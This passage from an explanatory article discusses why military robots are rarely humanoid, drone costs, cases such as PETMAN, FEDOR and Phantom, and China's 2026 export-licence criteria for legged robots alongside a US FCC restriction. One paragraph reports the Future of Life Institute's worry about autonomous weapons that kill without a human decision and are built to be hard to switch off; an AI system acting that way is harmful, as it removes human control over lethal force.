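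### Why most military robots are not humanoid

Real armies mostly buy flying, tracked or wheeled machines, unlike the governments in *R.U.R.*, which wanted humanoid soldiers. The reasons are much the same as in factories. A scout should be small or high up, a bomb-disposal robot needs a steady base and a long arm, and a gun bolted to a vehicle doesn't need a finger to pull its trigger. A standing humanoid is also easy to see and hit, and it may fall over if a single leg joint fails.

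Humanoids also cost more than small attack drones. Workshops in the war in Ukraine began making such drones without traditional factories, and production rose to more than 2 million a year, according to Denain and Rivière. The drones typically cost around $500 each, so an army could buy 27 for the $13,500 that Unitree charges for its child-sized G1, which would still need to be made fit for a battlefield.

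A human shape still makes sense for some military jobs. Boston Dynamics built the humanoid PETMAN for the US Army to test protective suits against chemical weapons. It needed a human shape because it had to walk, bend and sweat inside the suits as a soldier would. A human shape also makes sense more generally for urban fighting, because buildings are full of stairs and doors. According to Rediff's *China Imposes Export Controls On Walking Robots* (2026), Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping told Global Times that humanoids could carry supplies on the battlefield but could also be modified into lethal weapons.

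There is little public evidence of humanoid robots being tested in combat. In 2017 Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Rogozin, published a video of the humanoid FEDOR firing a pistol from each hand. He denied that Russia was building a Terminator, and two years later FEDOR flew to the International Space Station. More recently, *Time* magazine reported that the American start-up Foundation had sent two of its Phantom humanoids to Ukraine in February 2026, at first to support reconnaissance. Foundation openly develops Phantom for military use. Neither example shows that a humanoid can fight, and neither allows a comparison with a cheaper machine doing the same job.

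The Future of Life Institute criticizes the robot myth, but it still puts autonomous weapons first on its list of dangers. It worries about weapons that select and kill people without a human decision, and about weapons deliberately designed to be hard to switch off, so that an enemy can't disable them. It considers this a risk even with narrow AI. A drone running such software would be dangerous in the same way as a humanoid running it, and armies have far more drones.

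### Export licences for legged robots

China will require export licences for certain legged robots from 29 December 2026. The official announcement, published by Xinhua on 30 November, sets separate criteria for robots that walk on feet and robots with wheels at the ends of their legs. A robot that meets any one of the criteria needs a licence.

| Criterion | Robots with feet | Robots with wheeled legs |
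|---|---|---|
| Weight under rated load, with battery | at least 80 kg | at least 80 kg |
| Weight without battery | at least 65 kg | at least 65 kg |
| Stable operation in heat or cold | at 55 °C or above, or −30 °C or below | the same |
| Communication | radio or satellite | radio or satellite |
| Top speed | at least 20 km/h | at least 25 km/h |
| Range | at least 15 km | at least 25 km |
| Jump length | at least 60 cm | at least 100 cm |
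| Climbing height | at least 30 cm | at least 80 cm |

According to Global Times, the commerce ministry says the listed items can be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The criteria fit those jobs fairly well because they describe a machine that can cover a lot of rough ground in bad weather. They don't mention hands or a human appearance.

A note in the announcement exempts robots with one or two legs unless someone can join them into a listed robot. A two-legged humanoid as heavy as Honda's 210 kg P2 could therefore leave China without a licence, but an 80 kg robot dog would need one. HeadTopics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs* attributes the exemption to the limited military potential of humanoids, citing the Chinese government. That explanation seems to conflict with Song's warning, unless the government is thinking of today's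 humanoids and Song of later ones.

Trade may also have played a part. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the same outlet that the rules seem designed to let companies keep selling ordinary robots while China controls the most capable ones and their key components. Rui Ma, who follows Chinese technology companies, expects the rules to have a limited effect because many of Unitree's four-legged robots are too small and light to fall under them. The rules require licences rather than banning exports, so China can still allow any sale it likes.

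The exemption is narrower than it first seems because a separate part of the announcement controls software and technology for all legged robots, including humanoids. The software includes operating systems and systems for training AI models, and the technology includes dexterous hands, navigation and swarm coordination. A Chinese company could therefore sell a finished humanoid abroad but need a licence to share the design of the robot's hands. It is unclear how customs officers will treat the operating system already installed in the robot.

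On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, put foreign-made advanced robots on a list of products that can't receive the approval they need for sale. According to CAICT's *United States*, a notice from a Chinese research institute, the list covers humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous machines on wheels. The FCC is presumably concerned about what a connected machine could record or be told to do from a distance, which doesn't depend on its shape.
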